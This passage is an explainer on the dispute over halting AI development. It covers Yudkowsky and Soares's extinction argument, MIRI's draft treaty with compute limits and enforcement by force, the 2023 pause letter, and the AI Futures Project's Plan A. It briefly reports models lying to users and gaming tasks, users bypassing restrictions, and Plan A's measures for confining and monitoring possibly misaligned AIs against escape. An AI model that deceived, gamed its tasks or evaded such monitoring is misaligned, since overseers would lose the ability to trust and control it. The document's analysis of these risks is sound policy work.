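# The dispute over halting AI development: the objections to Yudkowsky's case and the answers to the charge of political naivety

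## What is in dispute and how the debate grew

The dispute over halting AI development is about whether governments should agree internationally to stop all work towards artificial intelligence that surpasses humans at thinking. The best-known advocates of a halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and Nate Soares, its president. They hold that if anyone built such a system with methods like today's, it would kill everyone on Earth. Some critics doubt that the danger is so great or so certain. Others think that delay would do more harm than good. Still others take the danger seriously but regard a worldwide halt as politically impossible, or fear the powers that states would need to enforce one. Many critics call the advocates naive about power, though they mean several different things by this, and the advocates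 say much the same of their critics.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Its behaviour comes from training, whereas programmers write out the behaviour of ordinary software line by line. Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure, then run fairly simple algorithms that adjust those numbers over months while processing trillions of words. The finished numbers, called weights, determine what the model does, but nobody can tell what that will be by looking at them. Running the finished model for users is a separate process called inference, so a ban on training new models would not stop existing chatbots from running.

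Compute is the processing power used for training and inference, measured in operations or numbers of chips. It matters politically because officials can count chips but have no agreed way to measure intelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the model's power, so a rule could apply to every run above some threshold. The proxy shifts over time because better algorithms can produce a more powerful model with the same amount of computation.

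Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. A system has goals in this sense if it acts as if it wanted something, whether or not it feels anything, as a chess engine does when it defends its queen and sets traps. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about that future technology and, as Kraus notes, do not claim that any existing system poses the danger they describe.

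People who want AI development slowed or stopped ask for different things. A halt is an enforced worldwide stop to development towards superintelligence, with no fixed end date. A pause is a stop meant to be temporary, by one developer, one country or all of them. A managed slowdown lets development continue at a limited pace, under agreed rules and inspection. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed "pacing" AI in September 2026. According to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, he wrote that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would stay rapid, though slower than it could be.

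The most confusion surrounds the unilateral stop, in which one company or country stops whether or not its rivals do. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes a mutual, enforceable agreement between the United States and China, and the opponent answers every time that America would be mad to stop alone. The opponent is a caricature, but the quotations Alexander gives the supporter are real. PauseAI, an activist group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book that no country should stop by itself and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, describes a sequence in which company leaders first agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China do, and then everyone else. Alexander concludes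 that almost nobody wants a unilateral stop. His supporter concedes that people could still oppose a mutual agreement, because China might refuse to sign one, or sign and cheat.

The other distinctions are less sharp. Alexander's supporter also suggests that the two governments build the apparatus for a pause in advance and agree on which danger sign would trigger it and which safety measures would let development resume. That plan has features of both a pause and a managed slowdown. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and with strong public support. A summary of the statement, which now appears online beside the Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), lists 134,015 signatories. The statement sets conditions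 for lifting the prohibition but no date, so it counts as a call for a halt even if some signatories expect the prohibition to end.

### From the 2022 post to the 2026 proposals

The campaign for a halt grew out of something close to despair. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, and that survival was "unattainable". Kraus describes the post as ostensibly an April Fools' joke, but Yudkowsky remained pessimistic afterward.

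*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, sums up his argument in three steps: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan; the right response is to maximise the logarithm of the odds of survival; and the way to do that is to adopt the frame of mind he called dying with dignity. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit to their base-2 logarithm. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent therefore counts for about as much as a rise from one third to one half, so someone who thinks the cause is nearly lost still has a reason to work for it. The reply assumes the first two steps but objects to the third, calling the slogan depressing and likely to weaken the effort it was meant to sustain.

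In the post, Yudkowsky expressed little hope in politics. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would bring about the same end perhaps a year later. Critics now make much the same argument against him, saying that restraint by some developers only gives others the lead. A stop that binds every developer is meant to answer this objection.

The idea of a stop reached a wide public the following spring. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared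 safety protocols for outside auditors to check, while other AI development could continue.

The Institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It leaked before its embargo ended, and some people who hadn't signed it found their names on it. Within six months it had more than 30,000 signatures.

The Future of Life Institute proposed a pause of six months. It admitted that the coordination it wanted would take longer, but hoped that the pause would help to gather political will. To the worry that other countries would catch up, it answered that six months was too short for that. That answer would not work for a halt of many years, so advocates of a longer halt need rival states to stop as well. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that same month that a pause was not enough and that the moratorium must be indefinite and worldwide.

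No pause followed. On the letter's first anniversary, Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Institute, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had "if anything" sped up. They put vast sums into the infrastructure for training larger models. Aguirre noted more movement among governments. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the first global AI safety summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act.

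How much of this the letter caused is hard to establish. The European Commission had proposed its law in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) says only that the draft grew stronger in the months after the letter. The Institute has an interest in claiming credit, but it does offer some direct evidence of influence, reporting that UNESCO used the letter to press its member states for faster progress on AI ethics. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter still thinks a pause is needed*, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who led the effort, still counts the letter a success because it made worry about AI respectable. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, who signed the letter, told Murray, a writer for the university, that he doubted anyone could carry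 out a real pause worldwide but thought the letter useful for raising awareness. The letter did not bring about the pause it asked for, but it probably helped the cause behind it.

MIRI announced in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025, and that November MIRI researchers published a draft treaty to halt AI development.

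By the summer of 2026 the debate included proposals to slow AI development, as well as the options of halting it or carrying on as usual. In July the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence to 2040. In September some of the people building frontier models also called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay with a plan for slowing development, and Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that the pace should drop. The Times of Israel reports that their agreement came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been moving towards very large stock market flotations at the time, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.

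None of this led the company heads to advocate a halt. Amodei's essay does include a full pause among the agreements governments might reach, but as the hardest to achieve.

### Who holds which position in 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI want AI development halted. The Future of Life Institute takes a similar position, calling for a conditional prohibition, as does PauseAI, which wants a pause enforced on every country by treaty. The AI Futures Project, Amodei and Altman favour forms of managed slowdown, but they differ over how much of it states must enforce and how much companies can begin on their own. Altman, for instance, said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation before acting on safety.

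Kraus doubts the premise but takes a middle position. He thinks it is unsettled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could overpower humanity, and how the world will change before such a system exists. But he does not conclude that the risk is negligible, and he thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. The Trump administration is at the opposite end of the debate from MIRI. It has favoured light regulation in the hope that American AI will surpass China's, and it resists a coordinated slowdown.

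### What "naive about power" means

The most common version of the charge is that those in power will not agree to stop. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that a slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the current state of the world, because it would take so much cooperation between companies and governments across borders. If she is right about a slowdown, a complete halt is even less likely. The charge is a prediction about how states and companies will behave, so the relevant evidence includes their interests, their past treaties and their chances of cheating undetected.

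A different objection is that governments would abuse the powers needed to enforce a halt. Enforcement would require tracking chips, entering the buildings that hold them and punishing those who break the rules. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would provide for monitoring most of the world's high-performance AI chips. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised a related worry that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful laboratories in one country set the limits for everybody, with a waiver from antitrust law. Gomez competes with those laboratories, and he was criticizing an arrangement between companies rather than a treaty between states. But in both cases the fear is that whoever administers the limits gains power over everyone who must obey them. Proof that governments can cooperate does not address that fear. A critic can consistently think that a halt is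 unlikely and that it would be dangerous if it happened, so the two objections need separate answers.

Critics also say that the campaign itself drives states and firms to race. A minister or an investor who hears that a machine may soon outthink all of humanity might be frightened, or might decide to own it first. The Future of Life Institute addressed a mild form of this complaint in 2023, when it answered the question of whether its letter merely fuelled hype about AI. It replied that no natural law rules out human-level AI, that many leading scientists think it achievable, and that the implications would be profound. This reply supports the truth of the warning, but a true warning can still speed up a race. Whether it has done so is a historical question that does not depend on whether a treaty is feasible.

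Advocates of a halt reply that it is naive to trust firms or governments with superintelligence. The signatories of the 2023 letter objected to leaving decisions about AI development to "unelected tech leaders". Aguirre wrote a year later that the leading developers had shown that they put speed and competitive advantage first, so safety would have to come from outside. The Institute argued in 2023, against governments that hope to win an AI race, that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. In a later study, *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

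That argument assumes that alignment fails. If a government aligned a superintelligence to its own wishes, it would have more power than any government has ever had, and advocates of a halt would consider that outcome no better. But their remedy also relies on governments, which would have to monitor the chips and enforce the ban. They can reply that an inspectorate that counts chips has far less power than the owner of a superintelligence.

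## The argument for a worldwide halt and the treaty drafted to carry it out

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for a halt starts with how engineers make AI systems and ends with a demand on every government in the world. Each step depends on the ones before it, and the early steps have much better evidence than the later ones.

### The argument in steps

1. Engineers train AI systems and do not design their behaviour, so nobody can be sure how a model will act in a situation unlike those it met in training.
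2. Training does not fix what a system comes to want. Developers reward outward behaviour, and many different sets of goals can produce the same behaviour during training and diverge later.
3. If a system much more capable than humans had aims that conflicted with theirs, it would win. It might kill people deliberately, for example to stop them building a rival system, or as a side effect of putting the world to some other use.
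4. Nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure of this kind would leave no one alive to learn from it.
5. Therefore no one, anywhere, may build superintelligence with present methods and present understanding.

The first step describes current engineering, and few people dispute it. MIRI's draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which adds only that researchers can sometimes find features in the weights that correspond to particular inputs or outputs.

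There is direct evidence for part of the second step. Users can still get around the restrictions developers put on their models. Some models lie to users or exploit flaws in a task to score well without doing the work, though developers have tried to prevent both. So current training does not reliably produce the behavior developers intend. This evidence does not show what a superintelligence would want, and on that question the book relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception. A process can therefore select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. But one case is little evidence of how often AI training would do the same.

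The third step rests almost entirely on analogy. Yudkowsky has compared a conflict with superintelligence to a ten-year-old playing chess against a leading chess program, or the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. Nobody can test these comparisons, since no superintelligence exists, and many critics of the argument attack this step. If the third step is true, much of the fourth follows. But the fourth also includes a forecast that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in systems already powerful enough to be fatal, so work on weaker systems will not prepare anyone for them.

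The advocates' argument for a halt also requires the premise that nobody knows how much further development would be safe. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk on an earlier draft of the treaty, Scher likened AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so he ought to brake now.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They take the figure from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance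 of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization at 10 to 25 per cent. Both estimates are informed guesses that include disasters short of extinction, so they do not establish a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. But the argument does not rely on Yudkowsky's near-certainty, so someone who finds him far too certain could still accept the treaty on these grounds.

### Why its authors reject a national pause and lighter regulation

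On this view, a pause by one country would only change who builds the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far the current frontier is from superintelligence, so these figures measure how quickly others would catch up, not how much time remains before someone builds it.

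They object to licensing and safety standards on the grounds that a regulator can only enforce a standard that somebody knows how to write, and nobody in government or industry knows how to align a superintelligence. They also argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a rule that permits development up to the point of danger may let developers pass that point.

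The same uncertainty is a reason not to wait for clearer signs of danger. Once a model that could do catastrophic harm exists, banning further training is not enough. Inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. By then, more chips would have spread around the world, and some governments might have built secret data centres.

A more hopeful plan is to stop briefly and let AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. But they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, that stronger ones would be dangerous, and that researchers would need good reason to trust the systems' help. They also accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a longer one because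 alignment may take more time than that, and because it is easier to end a long halt early than to renew a short one that has lapsed.

They also think better defences would not be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the new tools first.

### What the draft would prohibit

The draft has fifteen articles. Its authors call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to change them.

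Under Article I, each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent such work elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since no inspector could safely test for that, the article treats any unauthorized development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

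Article IV sets those limits by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach each limit on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
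| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that the authors assume. Sixteen of them, working at half their theoretical speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ a second, so they would take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to perform 10²² operations. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the prohibited threshold in under three hours.

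The upper limit is lower than the computation developers were already using when the treaty was drafted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. People could keep using these models, because many have public weights that nobody can recall, but the separate limit of 10²³ on further training would stop developers from improving them much.

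Anyone training a model in the middle range would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be present at the facility, check that the run used only techniques on an approved list, and approve it in writing. A laboratory in Brazil, for example, would need the consent of two foreign governments for a run lasting a few weeks on half a million dollars' worth of chips. The treaty's administrators could make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work they judged safe, even above the upper limit.

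Articles V, VI and VII concern the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. They would register the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Parties could normally trade chips with one another, but selling chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

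The chips in declared facilities could go on running existing models under continuous inspection. Whether inspectors could tell this apart from forbidden training is a technical question, but the draft puts the burden on the owner. If inspectors cannot be sure, the chips must be switched off.

Article VIII restricts research, and Scher and colleagues say they regret having to include it. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could train a prohibited model in about a week on 16 unmonitored chips. The restrictions would therefore cover better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways of spreading training over scattered chips, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The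 treaty would also ban funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited part of this research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

Article IX provides for checks on researchers through interviews, employment monitoring, and resident auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Monitoring a group that size seems manageable, but a new method might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher called verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points when he presented the earlier draft.

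### Who would decide

Article III creates a Coalition Technical Body to run the system, and an Executive Council above it whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days without the council's approval. Under Article XIV, the council can amend the treaty by consensus without a vote of the other parties, though it must hold a review conference with them every three years. Article XIII lets the technical body test permitted models to check whether the limits still make sense.

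Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects where power over AI already lies. It is also meant to satisfy two governments that distrust each other, because both would receive all the technical body's information and run their own verification with their intelligence agencies.

Under Article X, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours once the council calls for an inspection, up to 20 times a year. But the council needs consensus to call for one, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The same rule seems to let either block a finding, under the dispute procedure in Article XI, that it had broken the treaty. A veto would look suspicious, and whistleblowers, whom Article X protects and offers asylum, might supply the evidence anyway. Even so, the United States and China would each have to rely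 on their own intelligence and pressure to make the other comply. Against any other country, the council could order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

### Force, and the dispute over the *TIME* article

Article XII allows a party to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, governments must try sanctions, visa bans and the United Nations Security Council first. A strike must be proportionate, must stop once the threat is gone, and may not serve as a pretext for taking territory or overthrowing a government. The council reviews each action, but the article does not require a state to get its permission beforehand. Parties agree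 not to retaliate against a party that acts within these rules.

Yudkowsky had proposed the same idea to a wide audience more than two years earlier in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), his article for *TIME*. He demanded a moratorium on all large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. In some ways he went further than the later draft, since he wanted the large chip clusters shut down, while the draft would let them keep running existing models. If a country that refused to join was building a cluster, he wrote, others should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

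The passage overshadowed the rest of the article. The technology news site Futurism summed up his solution, in its own words, as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". Many people online accused him of calling for violence, and some claimed he wanted to use nuclear weapons. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made the charge more precise, arguing that Yudkowsky was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes on countries that allowed powerful AI, including nuclear powers.

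Yudkowsky answered that he wanted states to destroy such a data centre by conventional means, not nuclear strikes, even if its owner had nuclear weapons. He thought it safer to announce this plainly, because a government that expected its rivals to back down might build one anyway, which could lead to a war that neither side intended. He also said that he opposed private individuals using force against AI developers and wanted action through law and treaty, since states ultimately back all their laws with force. His defenders added that the threat of a strike is meant to prevent the data centre from being built, so that no strike takes place.

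This reply answers the charge that he was inciting attacks on laboratories. It is a weaker answer to the narrower complaint, because a treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. Another commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. Yudkowsky's side had cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The commenter thought Israel was right to strike, but noted that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had approved it.

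Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by appealing to self-defence. They cite Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may justify acting pre-emptively. But Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a country that trains a computer model has not attacked anyone in the usual sense. Scher and colleagues also list precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a technology they fear, but not that the law allows it or that a non-member, which has made no promise against retaliation, will refrain from hitting back.

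Others have questioned whether the argument can rely so heavily on the distinction between state and private force. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, used the example of the English Civil War. He argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I was legitimate because Parliament was loyal to norms that the king was violating, not because it was part of the state. Governments can act lawlessly, so a strike is not lawful merely because a government orders it.

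Yudkowsky proposed that a group of states should ban a technology worldwide and be prepared to fight any country that defied the ban. Describing this as a "call for violence" is misleading if it suggests terrorism or an immediate attack, and "enforcement of a treaty" is also misleading if the target never signed. Whether the proposal is reasonable depends mostly on the argument in the first five steps. If a single data centre could kill everyone on Earth, most governments would probably bomb it regardless of the treaty. If the danger is small or doubtful, the proposal risks a war between nuclear powers for little benefit.

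### Leaving the treaty and ending the halt

Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration. As is standard in arms control, a country may withdraw after 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. But the treaty adds unusual conditions. During those 12 months the country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and after it leaves it remains subject to Protective Actions like any other country outside the treaty. These conditions are meant to avoid a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it continued building nuclear weapons under sanctions. For governments that want a stronger guarantee, the drafters suggest switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

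Unlike Plan A, the draft names no target year. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment research has a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Development would then resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders could add other conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power. These proposals remain open to debate. Under the current draft, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place by refusing to amend them.

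In *TIME*, Yudkowsky guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more, at least half the sixty-odd years that researchers had needed to reach the systems of 2023. He hopes people would use the time to raise human intelligence by biological means, so that researchers abler than any alive today could work on alignment. He was tempted to allow only one exception to the moratorium, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and said he would drop even that if it complicated the rule. Scher and colleagues ask for a solution to alignment, but their conditions do not require that enhanced researchers find it.

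They do not promise that the halt would last long enough. A secret project might get close to superintelligence, and governments would then have to choose between letting it continue unseen and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

### What the authors concede about politics

Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist. As of mid-2025, they say, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, but they offer little evidence that leaders can be persuaded. They also list the treaty's drawbacks: the loss of useful AI and of the American lead, losses to industry and financial markets, the possible exposure of secrets to inspectors, and some new openings for authoritarian government. They consider the last a smaller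 danger than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence.

Scher told his audience that past arms control treaties prove that such controls are not absurd, but do not make this one normal or easy. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies develop AI. More powerful models are both more useful and more dangerous, and most people do not yet regard AI as they regard nerve gas. Scher also compared the business that a halt would have to stop with the market for the ozone-destroying chemicals that the Montreal Protocol phased out. That market was worth around $10 billion, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion. The ratio means little because it compares annual sales with share values, but the interests involved in AI are still larger.

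Delay would also weaken the draft. Its authors believed that it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence on their own. Inspectors could therefore let people run those models freely and concentrate on monitoring training. They warned that each further advance would make it less safe to let people run models freely and would make inspection harder.

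They therefore describe a possible path for governments that are not ready for the full treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures about chips and research, then open secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs. They would adopt the limits and the rest of the agreement only after testing inspection methods together. This path follows the gradual development of earlier arms control, and both governments would have to do little at the start. But AI development could continue during the first two stages, including the advances that the authors say would make their treaty harder to enforce.

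## The case for a managed slowdown

The draft treaty would stop AI training at a fixed limit and leave open when it might resume. Some people who share much of the fear behind the treaty think governments should instead let development continue under control. The fullest version of their case is Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, which a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026). *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story with technical supplements. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

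*AI 2040 Plan A* recommends this course but does not predict it. Its authors put the chance of anything like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a long interview with Kokotajlo. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026), written by a reader, explains that the scenario assumes the American government acts in the best interests of itself and the world, while China behaves as it would in reality. The scenario can therefore explore what might follow from good American decisions, but it is not evidence that America would make them.

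In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo lists five dangers of racing to superintelligence. He puts loss of control first, as Yudkowsky does, followed by concentration of power, war between great powers, mass unemployment, and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Much of Plan A's design comes from his fears about concentration of power and war. He worries about a few companies, or one president, commanding a huge workforce of AI systems, and about what a nuclear-armed state would do if it saw a rival about to gain such a workforce.

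### From the deal to the restart

Above all, Kokotajlo wants to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI and each generation speeds up the next. He gives even odds that AI will have fully automated this research by the end of 2028. Events move a little more slowly in the story, where AI dominates the 2028 American election and the new president makes a deal with China in 2029.

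The deal starts with tracking AI chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its listed authors, describes the method in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few firms design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments could license every new chip and send auditors to the factories. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and the governments would find most of the rest through sales records. By the scenario's estimate, they would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. All these chips would go to licensed data centres, where each government could inspect the other's chips.

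Training then stops for about six months while engineers fit existing data centres with monitoring equipment that lets them serve customers but prevents large training runs. Nobody yet makes this equipment at scale. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could start without it by sending people to check that the machines were switched off, but customers would then lose the use of those machines for the 6 to 18 months that he thinks a crash programme would need. He estimates that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

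When training resumes, both countries cap capability and raise the cap at the same rate. The same companies as before train the models, and each government regulates its own companies. Most of the improvement is meant to come from larger training runs, with relatively little from new algorithms. Kokotajlo thinks a bigger version of a familiar design is only slightly riskier than a smaller one, whereas the methods engineers use to align and control models might fail on a new kind of design.

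Development stops again when AI equals the top human experts in almost every profession. Alexander places this second pause in the mid-2030s, though Kokotajlo spoke of the late 2030s in the interview. Kokotajlo believes AI at this level would be weak enough to control but strong enough to transform the economy. In the story, American output almost doubles every year, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government pays every citizen a dividend from the proceeds. These figures come from the scenario's own economic modelling. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

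During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. Because these systems may not be trustworthy, the plan relies on confining them. The data centres' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models to find out whether such systems could break out.

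If all this works, the AIs help develop designs whose alignment people can understand or even prove. Around 2040 governments give AIs final authority over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while people continue to decide ordinary policy, and development towards superintelligence resumes soon afterwards. Alexander says the restart is quick for the sake of the story, and that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure, people should wait. Rodriguez and Cox likewise describe a pause that could continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment.

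Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopted Plan A. That is more than the 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, and he defends the plan only as better than the alternatives. He thinks the most likely cause would be regulators approving a dangerous system they believed was safe, most probably in the deal's early years.

### Total research transparency

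Under this rule, companies would publish activity logs from their training data centres in real time, along with their algorithms, training methods and alignment techniques. Other data centres would serve customers, whose conversations would stay private.

Companies would also keep the weights of their best models secret. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's two reasons for this. A covert project could use published weights to start its own intelligence explosion, and anyone could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse, for instance, to help design a biological weapon.

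Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought that ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He replies that a company audited monthly can do as it likes between visits. Dangerous research might also pass for harmless alignment work unless an expert looked at it, and rival companies and foreign governments have both the expertise and the motive to notice. He also thinks that publication would make it much harder for a company or a president to build a hidden political agenda into an AI that millions of people consult. The authors also expect companies to have less reason to race for better algorithms if they must share what they find.

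The partners would also use this openness about AI research to decide what to forbid. A supporter explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that the countries would discuss any research that alarmed them and perhaps ban it. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company developing a system that learns continually on the job, in a way that might break existing alignment methods. Outsiders would notice at once. If the Chinese regulator refused to intervene, the United States could protest, threaten tariffs or apply other diplomatic pressure. No global regulator would settle the matter, and a critic complains in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) that the deal has no decision procedures.

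The AI Futures Project has run about 100 role-playing exercises on the future of AI, about ten of which began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. Kokotajlo reports that those ten went much better on average. In one of them, the players limited compute but did not open up the research. Few people could work with the AIs, alignment advanced little over several years, and a new administration then lifted the limits and lost control. He recalls about two endings like this. These exercises can expose weaknesses in a plan, but they are poor evidence of how likely each outcome is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

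### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres, so a deal that failed could leave the world worse off than no deal. Suppose that in 2029 companies are a year away from superintelligence. If the deal collapsed in 2033, they would have far more computing power, and Kokotajlo thinks they might reach superintelligence in a month. Plan A therefore calls for each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement, so that both would fall back to roughly the computing power they had when it began.

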